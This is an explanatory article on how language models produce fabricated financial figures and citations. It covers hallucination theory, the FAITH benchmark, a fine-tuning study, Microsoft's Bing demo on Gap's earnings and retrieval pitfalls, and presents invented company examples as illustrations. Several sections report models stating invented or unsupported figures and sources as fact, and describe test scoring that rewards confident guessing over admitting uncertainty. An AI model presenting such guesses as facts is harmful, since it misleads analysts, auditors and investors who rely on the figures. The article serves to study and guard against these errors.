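# Fabricated figures and citations in AI-assisted financial analysis and reporting

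## What fabricated figures and citations are, and how financial documents are made

A fabricated figure is a number that a document presents as a reported fact or a calculation, but that neither the source nor correct arithmetic supports. A fabricated citation is a reference to a document, quotation or ruling that does not exist. People have always been able to produce both, and now language models do too. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. Model output that is false or unsupported but stated as fact is generally called hallucination. Such errors spread in finance because companies, auditors, analysts and advisers reuse one another's numbers.

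### The path of a number

Norwick Tools, an invented company, sold $480 million of hand tools in 2025. That figure starts as many thousands of ledger entries, one for each invoice. After the year ends, accountants reconcile the entries with bank and delivery records, correct them and add up the subsidiaries' sales. The total goes into the 10-K, the annual report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It appears there in the income statement, in the MD&A (where management explains the results in prose and tables) and in XBRL, a format in which companies tag each reported number so that software can read its meaning, unit and period. An outside auditor tests the financial statements and gives an opinion on them, but the opinion does not cover the MD&A.

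Data providers such as Bloomberg and FactSet copy the figure into their databases. An analyst at a securities firm pulls it into a spreadsheet, forecasts 2026 and publishes the result as broker research, the reports on companies and industries that such firms write for investors. An adviser or consultant then copies the number from the research or the database onto a slide for a client. The number is then four copies away from the ledger, and at each copy somebody may have rounded it, rescaled it or set it beside a figure from another year.

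Language models do part of the work at each of these steps. In 2024 staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, asked companies and audit firms, mostly larger ones, about their use of generative AI (models that produce new text or images). The accounting news site Going Concern reproduced the answers, which described limited use. Some companies used it to draft internal documents, compare themselves with competitors and do simple account reconciliations. Some audit firms let staff use it to write first drafts of memos and search internal accounting guidance. By March 2026 PwC and Deloitte were adopting AI agents (systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy) for tasks such as analysing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026).

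Data providers have built models into the products that analysts already use. According to *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025), FactSet announced its Mercury platform in December 2023, Capital IQ released Chat IQ in November 2024, and Bloomberg launched Document Insights, which answers questions over millions of company documents, in April 2025. With Mercury, an analyst can ask for data in ordinary language and get charts back, and one of its tools links Excel models to presentation templates and assembles the slides. Numbers can enter a single broker report through these tools in many places. Xue and colleagues studied reports that 21 brokerages issued between January 2022 and October 2024, and found that the average report cited 8.8 sources in its text, 3.5 in its figures and 7.7 in its tables.

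### How a language model writes a number

Suppose a user asks a model for Norwick's 2025 revenue and gives it no document. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow the text so far. It picks one, adds it and repeats, without consulting a filing. After the words "Norwick Tools reported revenue of $", the likely continuation is a string of digits, because digits follow such words almost everywhere in the model's training text. The digits may well be right if that text contained Norwick's results often enough, but the model will usually produce digits even if it didn't.

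Software around the model can add that missing step. The usual method is retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages from source documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Without such help, a model "cannot independently ground its claims in real world sources of truth", according to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator.

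Readers tend to take a smooth sentence and an exact figure as signs that somebody looked the matter up. That is a fair guess with human authors, since inventing a convincing decimal takes some effort. A model produces decimals because financial prose usually contains them, and it can generate "$512.7 million" as easily as "$480.0 million".

### Kinds of error

Here is Norwick's income statement as the 10-K would show it.

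| Norwick Tools, in thousands of dollars | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 480,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost of sales | 312,000 | 268,000 |
| Gross profit | 168,000 | 132,000 |
| Operating expenses | 108,000 | 92,000 |
| Operating income | 60,000 | 40,000 |

A model that writes about this company can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Error | Model output | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | "Revenue in 2025 was $512.7 million." | The figure is not in the statement and follows from no arithmetic on it. |
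| Wrong scale | "Revenue in 2025 was $480 thousand." | The statement counts in thousands, so 480,000 means $480 million. |
| Wrong period | "Revenue in 2025 was $400 million." | This is the 2024 figure. |
| Wrong company | "Norwick's operating income was $75 million." | This is the operating income of a competitor, Pellam Hardware. |
| Wrong calculation | "Revenue grew by 16.7%." | The increase of $80 million is 20% of 2024 revenue; 16.7% comes from dividing by 2025 revenue. |
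| Fabricated citation | "See Norwick Tools, *Supplement to the 2025 Annual Report*, p. 14." | Norwick published no supplement. |
| Misattributed citation | "Norwick expects sales to grow 15% in 2026 (10-K for 2025)." | The 10-K exists but contains no such forecast. |

The first five are fabricated figures, but some are harder to catch than others. The wrong scale is easy to notice because the figure is absurd beside an operating income of $60 million. The wrong period is harder to catch because a reader who searches the 10-K for 400,000 will find it in the revenue row, one column over. Searching doesn't help with the growth rate either, because neither 16.7% nor the correct 20% appears in the statement, so the reader has to redo the calculation. A misattributed citation passes the quickest check, whether the document exists, and a reader can find the error only by opening the document and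 reading it.

Researchers also classify errors by whether the model was given a source document. An intrinsic error contradicts the document, while an extrinsic error is a false claim about the world made without one. The figure "$512.7 million" is an intrinsic error if the user pasted in the income statement and an extrinsic error if the user only asked a question. In *FAITH*, a test of how faithfully models handle the tables in annual reports, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that intrinsic errors matter more in finance because financial data change quickly, depend on context and are often private, which makes a model's memory a poor source for them. This argument is persuasive for tools that work on filings but less so for citations, because an author who asks a model for supporting literature often supplies no document.

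Some cases are borderline. If a model is given the statement and reports that Norwick spent $21 million on research, nothing in the statement contradicts it, because the statement has no line for research. Zhang and colleagues count output that "contradicts or misrepresents" the given material as intrinsic, which would cover this case if the model presents the statement as its source. The FRC instead lists five deficiencies in model output: hallucinations (by which it means fabricated information), omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Under that scheme, the misattributed forecast might count as a distortion and the bad growth rate as faulty reasoning, so a firm that counts only "hallucinations" in that narrow sense could miss both.

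### Fraud, slips and fabrications

Accounting fraud requires a person who intends to deceive. If Norwick's finance chief books $20 million of sales that never happened, the ledger is false, and the 10-K, the database and the analyst's spreadsheet will all show the same $500 million. An ordinary error is unintentional, such as when somebody types 840 for 480 or a spreadsheet formula points at the wrong column. A model's fabrication also happens without anyone meaning to mislead, but there may be no misread cell or mistyped key to find. An analyst who learns that a model made up a number and publishes it anyway, however, is deceiving readers.

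Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, argues that firms designed their traditional reviews to catch human mistakes, such as misjudgment, wrong extraction and wrong calculation, rather than the risks that AI brings. This contrast is a little too sharp, because a model can also take a figure from the wrong column, and a reviewer who compares the figure with its source will catch the error whether a person or a model made it. The argument applies better to invented sources, which reviewers had less reason to expect from a colleague.

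An outsider who finds "$400 million" where the figure should be "$480 million" usually cannot tell which of these things happened, because the published page doesn't record how the error got there. The evidence (the instructions typed into the model, the spreadsheet's version history, the emails) is inside the firm, and even the firm may not have all of it. Insightful Accountant's *Thomson Reuters study finds Governance needs to catch up to AI-adoption* (2026) reports Thomson Reuters data in which 35.4% of tax and audit respondents admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not authorised, at least occasionally. Xue and colleagues had the same problem in their research. They had 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covers, but they could not observe whether any analyst had used Mercury, so they inferred exposure from whether the report cited FactSet.

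Even with the 10-K open, a reader cannot always check a figure. When Zhang and colleagues built their test, financial experts reviewed 1,124 numerical expressions from the MD&A sections of nine companies and judged whether a reader could recover each one from the tables and surrounding text. Only 300 were recoverable, 212 by looking up a single table cell and 88 by calculation. Nine companies is a small sample, but the result suggests that a good deal of what management writes about its own results cannot be checked against the nearby tables and text. A fabricated citation can be easier to identify, because a typing error may garble a page number, but only a person or a program could have composed a complete, plausible title for a paper that does not exist.

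### Who signs, and how far each group uses AI

Company management is the first to answer for a company's financial reports. In the United States, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a certification that accompanies the 10-K. The finance teams under them use AI in most companies, though surveys disagree on how many. In a May and June 2025 survey of 183 finance leaders by the business research company Gartner (2025), 59% reported AI in their finance function, up from 37% in 2023 but barely changed from 58% in 2024. PYMNTS (2026) found that 86.7% of chief financial officers at large organisations were using generative AI for capital management alone by December 2025. Company size and the later date may account for some of the gap. Finance teams mostly gain speed from AI. Among adopters in the 2026 "report card" from Gartner (2026), 66% named efficiency and productivity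 as a top benefit, while forecasting and insight generation were among the lowest-rated uses.

Among internal auditors, who are company staff and sign no public opinion, 93% of 161 chief audit executives reported "some level of AI use" in a May 2026 webinar poll by Gartner (2026), a phrase that covers even light use. In a larger poll of 743 audit professionals, Gartner (2026) found that generative AI use was concentrated in planning, drafting and reviewing drafts, with 30% using AI for audit testing, where auditors examine the numbers themselves.

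The outside auditor signs the opinion on the accounts and still answers for it when a model is used. In the UK, accountability for the quality of audit output "remains unchanged", according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. Adoption varies among audit firms. One third of US audit firms used no AI in any form, according to a CPA.com survey reported in Accounting Today's *Auditors adopting new tech and methods, but many lag behind*. This is consistent with a survey by the research firm IDC, in which 66% of US firms had AI in their strategy, in selected functions or in pilot projects, according to Williams (2026), *US audit firms shift focus from AI adoption to oversight*. The IDC survey counts pilots and was paid for by Caseware, which sells audit software. The largest firms are further along. In 2025, the FRC found that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), BDO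 and Forvis Mazars had built AI into their UK audits without formally measuring its effect on audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025).

Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government. It found that 40% worked in organisations that used generative AI, up from 22% a year before. Among tax and accounting respondents who used generative AI, 69% used it for tax research, 57% for summarising documents and 53% for accounting or bookkeeping. More than half of all respondents used public tools such as ChatGPT.

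A research analyst in the United States certifies that a report expresses the analyst's own views, but this does not guarantee that each figure is correct. CFA Institute (2026), the professional body for investment analysts, describes AI as a layer on top of the analyst's other software, with the analyst overseeing the work, checking data sources and references, and remaining accountable. It is hard to tell how many analysts work this way. Hebbia, which sells AI to financial firms, surveyed 529 investment and deal professionals and found that 93% were using or evaluating AI, but only 25% called it fully integrated across their firm or team, according to CFOtech Australia's *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* (2026). Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Christ and colleagues in which 58% of professional analysts were reluctant to adopt generative AI in their research,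 and 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias. Both results can be true, since someone evaluating a tool may also be reluctant to use it.

Investment advisers and fund managers send clients documents under their firm's name. *AI in Asset Management*, an article by the vendor AllMind, quotes a 2025 survey by the hedge fund trade body AIMA in which 95% of 150 managers used generative AI. Clients use it too. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) reports a survey by the advisory firm Brunswick in which 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research, and 46% said they were more likely to skip a company's earnings call and read an AI summary. A number may therefore pass through one model when a firm writes a report and another when an investor analyzes it.

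Management consultants usually don't sign anything comparable to an audit opinion, and their obligations depend mainly on the contract with the client. Public evidence about their use of language models comes more from individual cases than from surveys. These cases include the Deloitte, EY and KPMG reports in which readers found false references or case studies.

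## How language models produce wrong financial figures

A language model may guess a figure when it has no document to work from, and it may misread the document or get the arithmetic wrong when it does have one. Researchers have measured both kinds of failure, mostly in models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Why models guess

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust it with example answers, human ratings and tests until it responds usefully to questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false statements to both stages in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

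Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A small company's quarterly revenue, like a person's birthday, follows no such pattern, so a model that has not seen the figure often enough cannot work it out from other figures. Suppose Norwick Tools sold $121.3 million of tools in the third quarter of 2025. A model may have learned enough about Norwick to place the figure between $100.1 million and $140.0 million. In steps of $0.1 million, that range contains 400 candidates, and nothing about hand tools makes $121.3 million a better answer than $118.6 million.

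Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods picked at random, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that for any pretrained model:

false output rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

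Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text.

Norwick's quarter has 399 false figures and two valid answers, namely $121.3 million and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 400 figures gives each of them 1/400, just under the cut-off of 1/399. It therefore sorts every figure as false, which is right for the falsehoods and wrong for the true one, so its sorting error is one half. No figure lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound comes to 2 × 0.5 − 2/399, or 0.995, which means that at least 99.5% of this model's answers will be false. (The exact share is 399 in 400.)

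Pretraining aims to make a model good at predicting text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict text badly, so the errors appear even if every training document is accurate.

A second result is that, under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Company figures fit this only loosely. Norwick's quarterly revenue would probably appear in a filing, in a press release and as the comparison figure in the following year's filing. It is also less arbitrary than a birthday, because it usually lies near the previous quarter's revenue. That helps the model guess closer to the truth, but makes a wrong guess harder to notice.

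Models can also get a fact wrong when it appears often in their training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that references to books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models often fabricate them. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

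### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers judge models largely by test scores, and most tests give no credit for that answer. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave it no credit and one gave it some.

Suppose the model's best guess for Norwick's quarter has a 2% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing scores 0.02 points on average, slightly more than the zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and zero for "I don't know". At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, and the same guess scores an average of 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 3, or −2.92. Guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining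 only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They added a precaution in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cannot catch a confident wrong answer that the model gives both times. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The other three models also made fewer errors and lost some accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a precaution that removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the precaution improved the scores of all four models. The experiment did not measure how much weight developers give to accuracy when they choose between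 versions of a model.

Models with equal knowledge can differ a good deal in how readily they guess. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered about 57% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 86%, 36% and 50%, according to the website Live in the Future. The hallucination rate is presumably the percentage of false answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions falsely and Claude Opus 4.7 about 15%. The site instead divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one, which cannot be right because 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%.

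A model that lacks a figure does not have to invent one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer. A search tool also helps, but the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### What models remember about company revenue

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested this kind of recall on real companies. They collected 197,011 annual revenue figures from 1980 to 2022 for 17,621 companies listed in the United States, then asked models for each company's revenue in a given year without supplying any document. They tested four models on the full set and three more expensive ones on smaller samples. They counted a number within 10% of the true figure as correct and any other number as a hallucination, and put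 answers without a number in a third category.

Meta's Llama 3 70B gave correct figures for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995, although the SEC's online database goes back to 1995. With each tenfold increase in a company's stock market value, the odds of a correct answer from this model rose by a factor of about 2.7, and the odds of a false figure rose by a factor of about 1.2. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

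The models gave both correct answers and false figures more often for larger, better-known companies, which means that they declined to give a number more often for small ones. This is a partial exception to the idea that models always guess. Correct answers increased with company size much faster than false figures did, which suggests that when a model does give a number for a small company, it is less likely to be right.

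The 10% margin is generous enough that $440 million would count as correct for Norwick's $480 million, which is too large an error for an analyst to publish. The questions also covered only annual revenue. Recall is probably worse for quarterly figures, which appear in fewer documents. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### FAITH: restoring a hidden number

Analysts who know about these problems give the model the filing. FAITH, a test built by Zhang and colleagues, measures the errors that remain. Each question is a sentence from the MD&A with one number hidden, which the model has to restore. The model gets the tables from that section, the text that introduces each table, and the sentences just before and after the one with the gap. It also gets a hint about the type of number missing, such as a percentage or an absolute amount. Both question and answer come from the filing, so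 nobody has to write questions by hand, as people did for the older FinQA test. Because the model is given the tables, FAITH doesn't test the harder task of finding the right document first.

The main set uses 10-Ks that 453 S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. Zhang and colleagues drew ten random sentences from each filing and kept a number only if three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) all classified it as recoverable from the supplied material. This left 2,406 numbers. The average filing supplied about 19 tables.

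They sorted the numbers into four types by the reasoning needed. Norwick's income statement can illustrate each of them.

| Type | What it needs | Norwick example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | One table cell | Revenue was $480 million. |
| Comparative calculation | One measure in two periods or categories | Revenue grew by 20% (80 ÷ 400). |
| Bivariate calculation | Two different measures | Gross profit was 35% of revenue (168 ÷ 480). |
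| Multivariate calculation | Three or more measures, or several steps | Gross margin rose by 2 percentage points (168 ÷ 480 − 132 ÷ 400). |

To mark an answer, the software converts it and the figure in the filing to base units, so that "$1.23 billion" and "$1,230 million" become the same value. It then rounds both to the precision of the less precise number and compares them. If the filing's figure is 27.3%, answers of 27.27% and 27% both pass. The unit, such as dollars or per cent, must also match.

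This is sensible for decimals but lenient for round numbers. The rule treats trailing zeros as rounding, so "$480 million" counts as accurate only to the nearest $10 million, and an answer of $476 million would pass under the rule as Zhang and colleagues describe it.

The table below gives the percentage of numbers that six of the sixteen models restored correctly, with the number of items in brackets.

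| Model | All (2,406) | Lookup (1,606) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 30.6 | 27.1 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 0.0 |

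Part of Llama's low score comes from scale errors, such as "$150" for $150 million. Financial tables invite this mistake because they usually give the scale once, at the top, and not in each cell. If the marker forgave scale errors, Llama's accuracy would rise from 37.0% to 57.7%, which would remove about a third of its errors. (Zhang and colleagues describe the 37.0% as accuracy on the value alone, but their results table gives 40.9% for that and 37.0% for value and unit together.)

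On the main set, Llama, Gemini and Qwen did better on bivariate calculations, which use two measures, than on lookups. This doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets more complex. Their smaller pilot set of 300 numbers, which financial experts labelled by hand, does support it. There Llama restored 66.0% of lookups but 31.8% of bivariate calculations. Scale may also explain the main-set result, because many bivariate calculations produce a percentage, so the model can't get the answer wrong by dropping thousands or millions.

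### The Mohawk Commons calculation

In one test item, a model can read every figure correctly and still be wrong by tens of millions of dollars. The filing says that an investment fund called Fund V acquired a 90% interest in a venture, and the venture bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. The hidden number is the $20.2 million that the fund paid for its interest.

The sentence alone doesn't contain enough information to calculate the answer, because the venture paid for part of the shopping centre with a mortgage. A table elsewhere in the section lists the reporting company's share of the property as 18.1% and its share of the mortgage as $7.2 million. The answer can be calculated from these figures and the sentence. Among the models whose answers Zhang and colleagues discuss, only Gemini 2.5 Pro found this method.

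| Step, in millions of dollars | Calculation | Gemini's result | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mortgage | 7.2 ÷ 0.181 | 39.7 | 39.78 |
| Price less mortgage | 62.1 − mortgage | 22.4 | 22.32 |
| The fund's 90% | × 0.90 | 20.2 | 20.09 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the full price and answered $55.9 million, nearly three times the true figure. Both inputs appear in the sentence and the multiplication is correct, so a reviewer who checked only those would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to know that buyers of shopping centres usually borrow, and would then have to look for the debt.

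Gemini's answer was also partly lucky. It truncated 39.78 to 39.7 instead of rounding it to 39.8. Correct rounding would have given $20.1 million, which the matching rule would have marked wrong. The last digit cannot be determined because the table's figures are themselves rounded. A mortgage share listed as $7.2 million could be anything from $7.15 million to $7.25 million, which puts the final answer between about $19.8 million and $20.3 million.

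### How reliable the FAITH scores are

The hardest type, complex calculations, has only ten items. Gemini answered nine correctly (90%) and Claude eight (80%). A 95% confidence interval around nine out of ten runs from roughly 60% to 98%, so the test is too small to rank the two models on these calculations. In the pilot, Claude restored three of eight such items. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure rate of 10–20% on the most complex calculations as a "critical barrier" to using the models, but on the main set this rate is based on only three wrong answers.

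A second problem is that three of the tested models chose the items. The pilot gives an idea of the effect, because human experts also judged its numbers. The three models unanimously accepted 276 of the 300 numbers that the experts called recoverable. The 24 excluded numbers were probably among the harder ones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may make the test too easy. The models also unanimously accepted 11 numbers that the experts considered unrecoverable, about 4% of everything they accepted. If the main set contains a similar share, some of the errors in Claude's 4.4% error rate may be faults in the test.

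Claude's published scores are also inconsistent. Averaging its scores on the four item types, weighted by the number of items in each, gives about 92%, not the published total of 95.6%. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Llama. One of Claude's figures must be wrong, possibly the 82.6% for comparative calculations, which doesn't fit its other results. In the pilot, Gemini came first with 95.0% and Claude second with 93.0%, so it is unclear which of the two was better.

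The filings were public before several of these models came out, so a model may have filled in some numbers from memory without reading the tables. FAITH mainly measures accuracy, so a model gets no credit for declining to answer, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

These results come from models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have replaced the three leaders and very probably make fewer such mistakes. In FAITH, the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3 restored 81.3% of the numbers, compared with 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The more recent results from the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues and from AA-Omniscience measure recall of general facts, so they cannot replace a test on company tables. FAITH is therefore more useful for identifying which errors to look for than for estimating how often current models will make them.

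### Training on financial text

Firms that want a model to write like an analyst may fine-tune one, which means training it further on a small specialised collection of text. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that this can make false figures far more common. They made two financial versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. They trained the first on about 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, such as summarising results, and the second on those examples plus 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

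All three models then summarised 240 texts, made up of 160 synthetic texts and 80 excerpts from real 10-Ks. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts. The rest contained none, though some of those gave percentages. Li and Liu counted unsupported claims at three levels, based on how hard they are to detect. Software can find overt claims by searching for currency signs beside numbers. To find amounts without a currency sign, it has to extract the numbers and compare them with the source. Detecting claims that only imply a quantity requires interpreting the sentence.

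| Level and example | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, concepts and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit: "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit: "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last model's overt rate, but its tables give 90.8%.)

The original model looks worst on the bottom row. Li and Liu attribute this to their detection software, which flagged phrases such as "remained stable" even when the model had taken them faithfully from the source. Two people who checked a sample of 50 texts found that the software had also missed nearly half of the errors at each of the two covert levels. The overt row is more reliable but still includes false positives. The software flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of 10-K excerpts that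 contained amounts, mostly because the model had correctly repeated those amounts.

The texts without any amounts avoid this problem, because any sum of money in their summaries must come from somewhere else. For these texts, the original model produced an overt false figure in one of 120 summaries, compared with 96.7% of summaries from the first financial version and 90.0% from the second. A difference that large could remain even with considerable measurement error.

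The same false figures often recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's, whatever the source text was about. Li and Liu call this template injection. One source passage, from Nvidia's 10-K, said data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The first financial version reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a fall in operating income, none of which was in the passage. The model had apparently learned to include revenue, growth and cash flow in a financial summary whether or not the source gave them.

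Li and Liu also argue that calculation exercises make the problem worse, since the second version had the higher overall rate. The evidence for this is weaker. On the texts without amounts, the second version did slightly better than the first. The second version also had more training, so Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt rate was only 64.6%, but it tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for false figures. They accept that this lowered its rate, yet they treat the 26.2-point gap between it and the second version as unaffected, even though lowering one rate widens the gap.

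A separate version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 exercises, while the original model did so on none. A model this small can evidently get better at arithmetic, but that does not teach it when to leave a number out.

Li and Liu tested only one model, which had seven billion parameters (small by current standards) and was trained on narrow synthetic examples. Larger models may fabricate figures less often, or they may fabricate figures that fit the company better and are harder to spot. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the large commercial models that most analysts use. A firm that has fine-tuned its own model can easily repeat the most informative part of the experiment by giving the model passages that contain no amounts and counting the sums of money in its summaries.

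## What changes when the model is given the source documents

A model that has the filing doesn't have to guess a figure from memory. It can still report the wrong figure, as happened when Microsoft gave one of the first public demonstrations of an AI search engine.

### Bing and Gap's results, February 2023

Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi opened the clothing retailer Gap's investor relations site and asked the new Bing chatbot for the "key takeaways" from Gap's latest earnings release, according to South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, later went through the answer sentence by sentence in a blog post, archived as the AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). The table compares the statements Brereton quoted with the release Gap Inc. (2022) published in November. "Adjusted"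 figures leave out one-off items, such as a $53 million impairment charge (a write-down of assets) from ending the Yeezy Gap clothing line.

| Bing's statement | Gap's release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2% | The same | Right |
| Gross margin of 37.4%, adjusted | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted | Wrong label |
| Merchandise margin down 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points) | Down 480 reported, 370 adjusted | Right as an adjusted figure |
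| Operating margin of 5.9%, adjusted | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted | Wrong |
| Earnings per share of $0.42, adjusted | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted | Wrong |
| Full-year sales growth in the low double digits | Fourth-quarter sales could fall by mid-single digits | Wrong |
| Full-year operating margin of about 7% | No forecast | Unsupported |
| Full-year earnings per share of $1.60 to $1.75 | No forecast | Unsupported |

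Brereton called the 5.9% "completely made up" because it appears nowhere in the release, but Bing may have reached it through an incomplete calculation. The reconciliation table in the Gap Inc. (2022) release starts from operating income of $186 million, adds back the $53 million charge and subtracts an $83 million gain on the sale of a distribution centre. That leaves $156 million, or 3.9% of sales. Adding back the charge without subtracting the gain gives $239 million, which is 5.9% of sales. The match could be a coincidence.

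Bing's earnings-per-share forecast may come from the wrong year. In May 2021 Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year, the same range Bing gave for 2022. The sales forecast has no such match, and a reader could have rejected it using the release alone. Gap's sales over the first nine months had fallen from $12.1 billion to $11.4 billion. To grow by even 10% over the full year, Gap would have needed about $7.0 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with about $4.6 billion a year earlier.

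Brereton's post also contains an error. It gives the adjusted fall in merchandise margin as 480 basis points, but that is the reported figure, and Bing's 370 was correct. People as well as models evidently confuse adjusted and reported figures.

Bing also compared Gap with Lululemon and got several of those figures wrong. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reports that CNN found Bing had credited answers to sources that did not contain the information. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period. The demonstration is nearly four years old and does not show how often current products fail, but it remains a useful example because the document and the answer are both public.

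### From filing to answer

Retrieval grounding usually has six steps, and filings cause particular problems at each. Suppose an analyst queries a system that holds ten years of Norwick Tools' filings.

Software first splits each filing into passages, which may be a paragraph, a page or a whole section long. If it cuts Norwick's income statement just below the heading, one passage will contain "Revenue 480,000 400,000" without the words "in thousands of dollars" or the years above the columns. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) recommends that each passage keep its heading, source and table context. Splitting by page does not always preserve this information. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested models on 875 questions answerable from pages of recent US filings, and for 30 of the questions, the page with the answer did not state the units.

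The system then indexes the passages for searching. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. A vector index turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. Companies reuse much of their wording from year to year, so the 2024 and 2025 reports may both say that "revenue increased because of higher demand for cordless tools". The two sentences get nearly the same list, although an analyst needs only one of them.

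When the analyst asks a question, the system searches for the passages that match it best, and it may return a figure that has since been restated. Suppose Norwick first reported 2024 revenue of $410 million, then restated it as $400 million in the 2025 10-K after closing a product line. Both figures are genuine, and both passages match a question about 2024 revenue. If the system returns the older passage, the model will calculate 2025 growth of 17% instead of 20%.

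Next, the system places the few highest-ranked passages, often five, in the prompt (the text that the model receives). The model doesn't receive the lower-ranked passages or the text surrounding the selected ones. If a subsidiary, Norwick Fasteners, files its own annual report, both its report and its parent's will probably call the filer "the Company". The model could then take a passage that gives "the Company's revenue" as $96 million from the subsidiary's report and present the figure as the parent's revenue.

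When the model writes its answer, it can misinterpret a number if the search missed a relevant footnote. Norwick's operating income of $60 million might include a $12 million gain on the sale of a warehouse, which the company discloses only in a note thirty pages later. Without that note, the model would report the full $60 million as profit from selling tools. The gain on Gap's distribution centre was a similar item.

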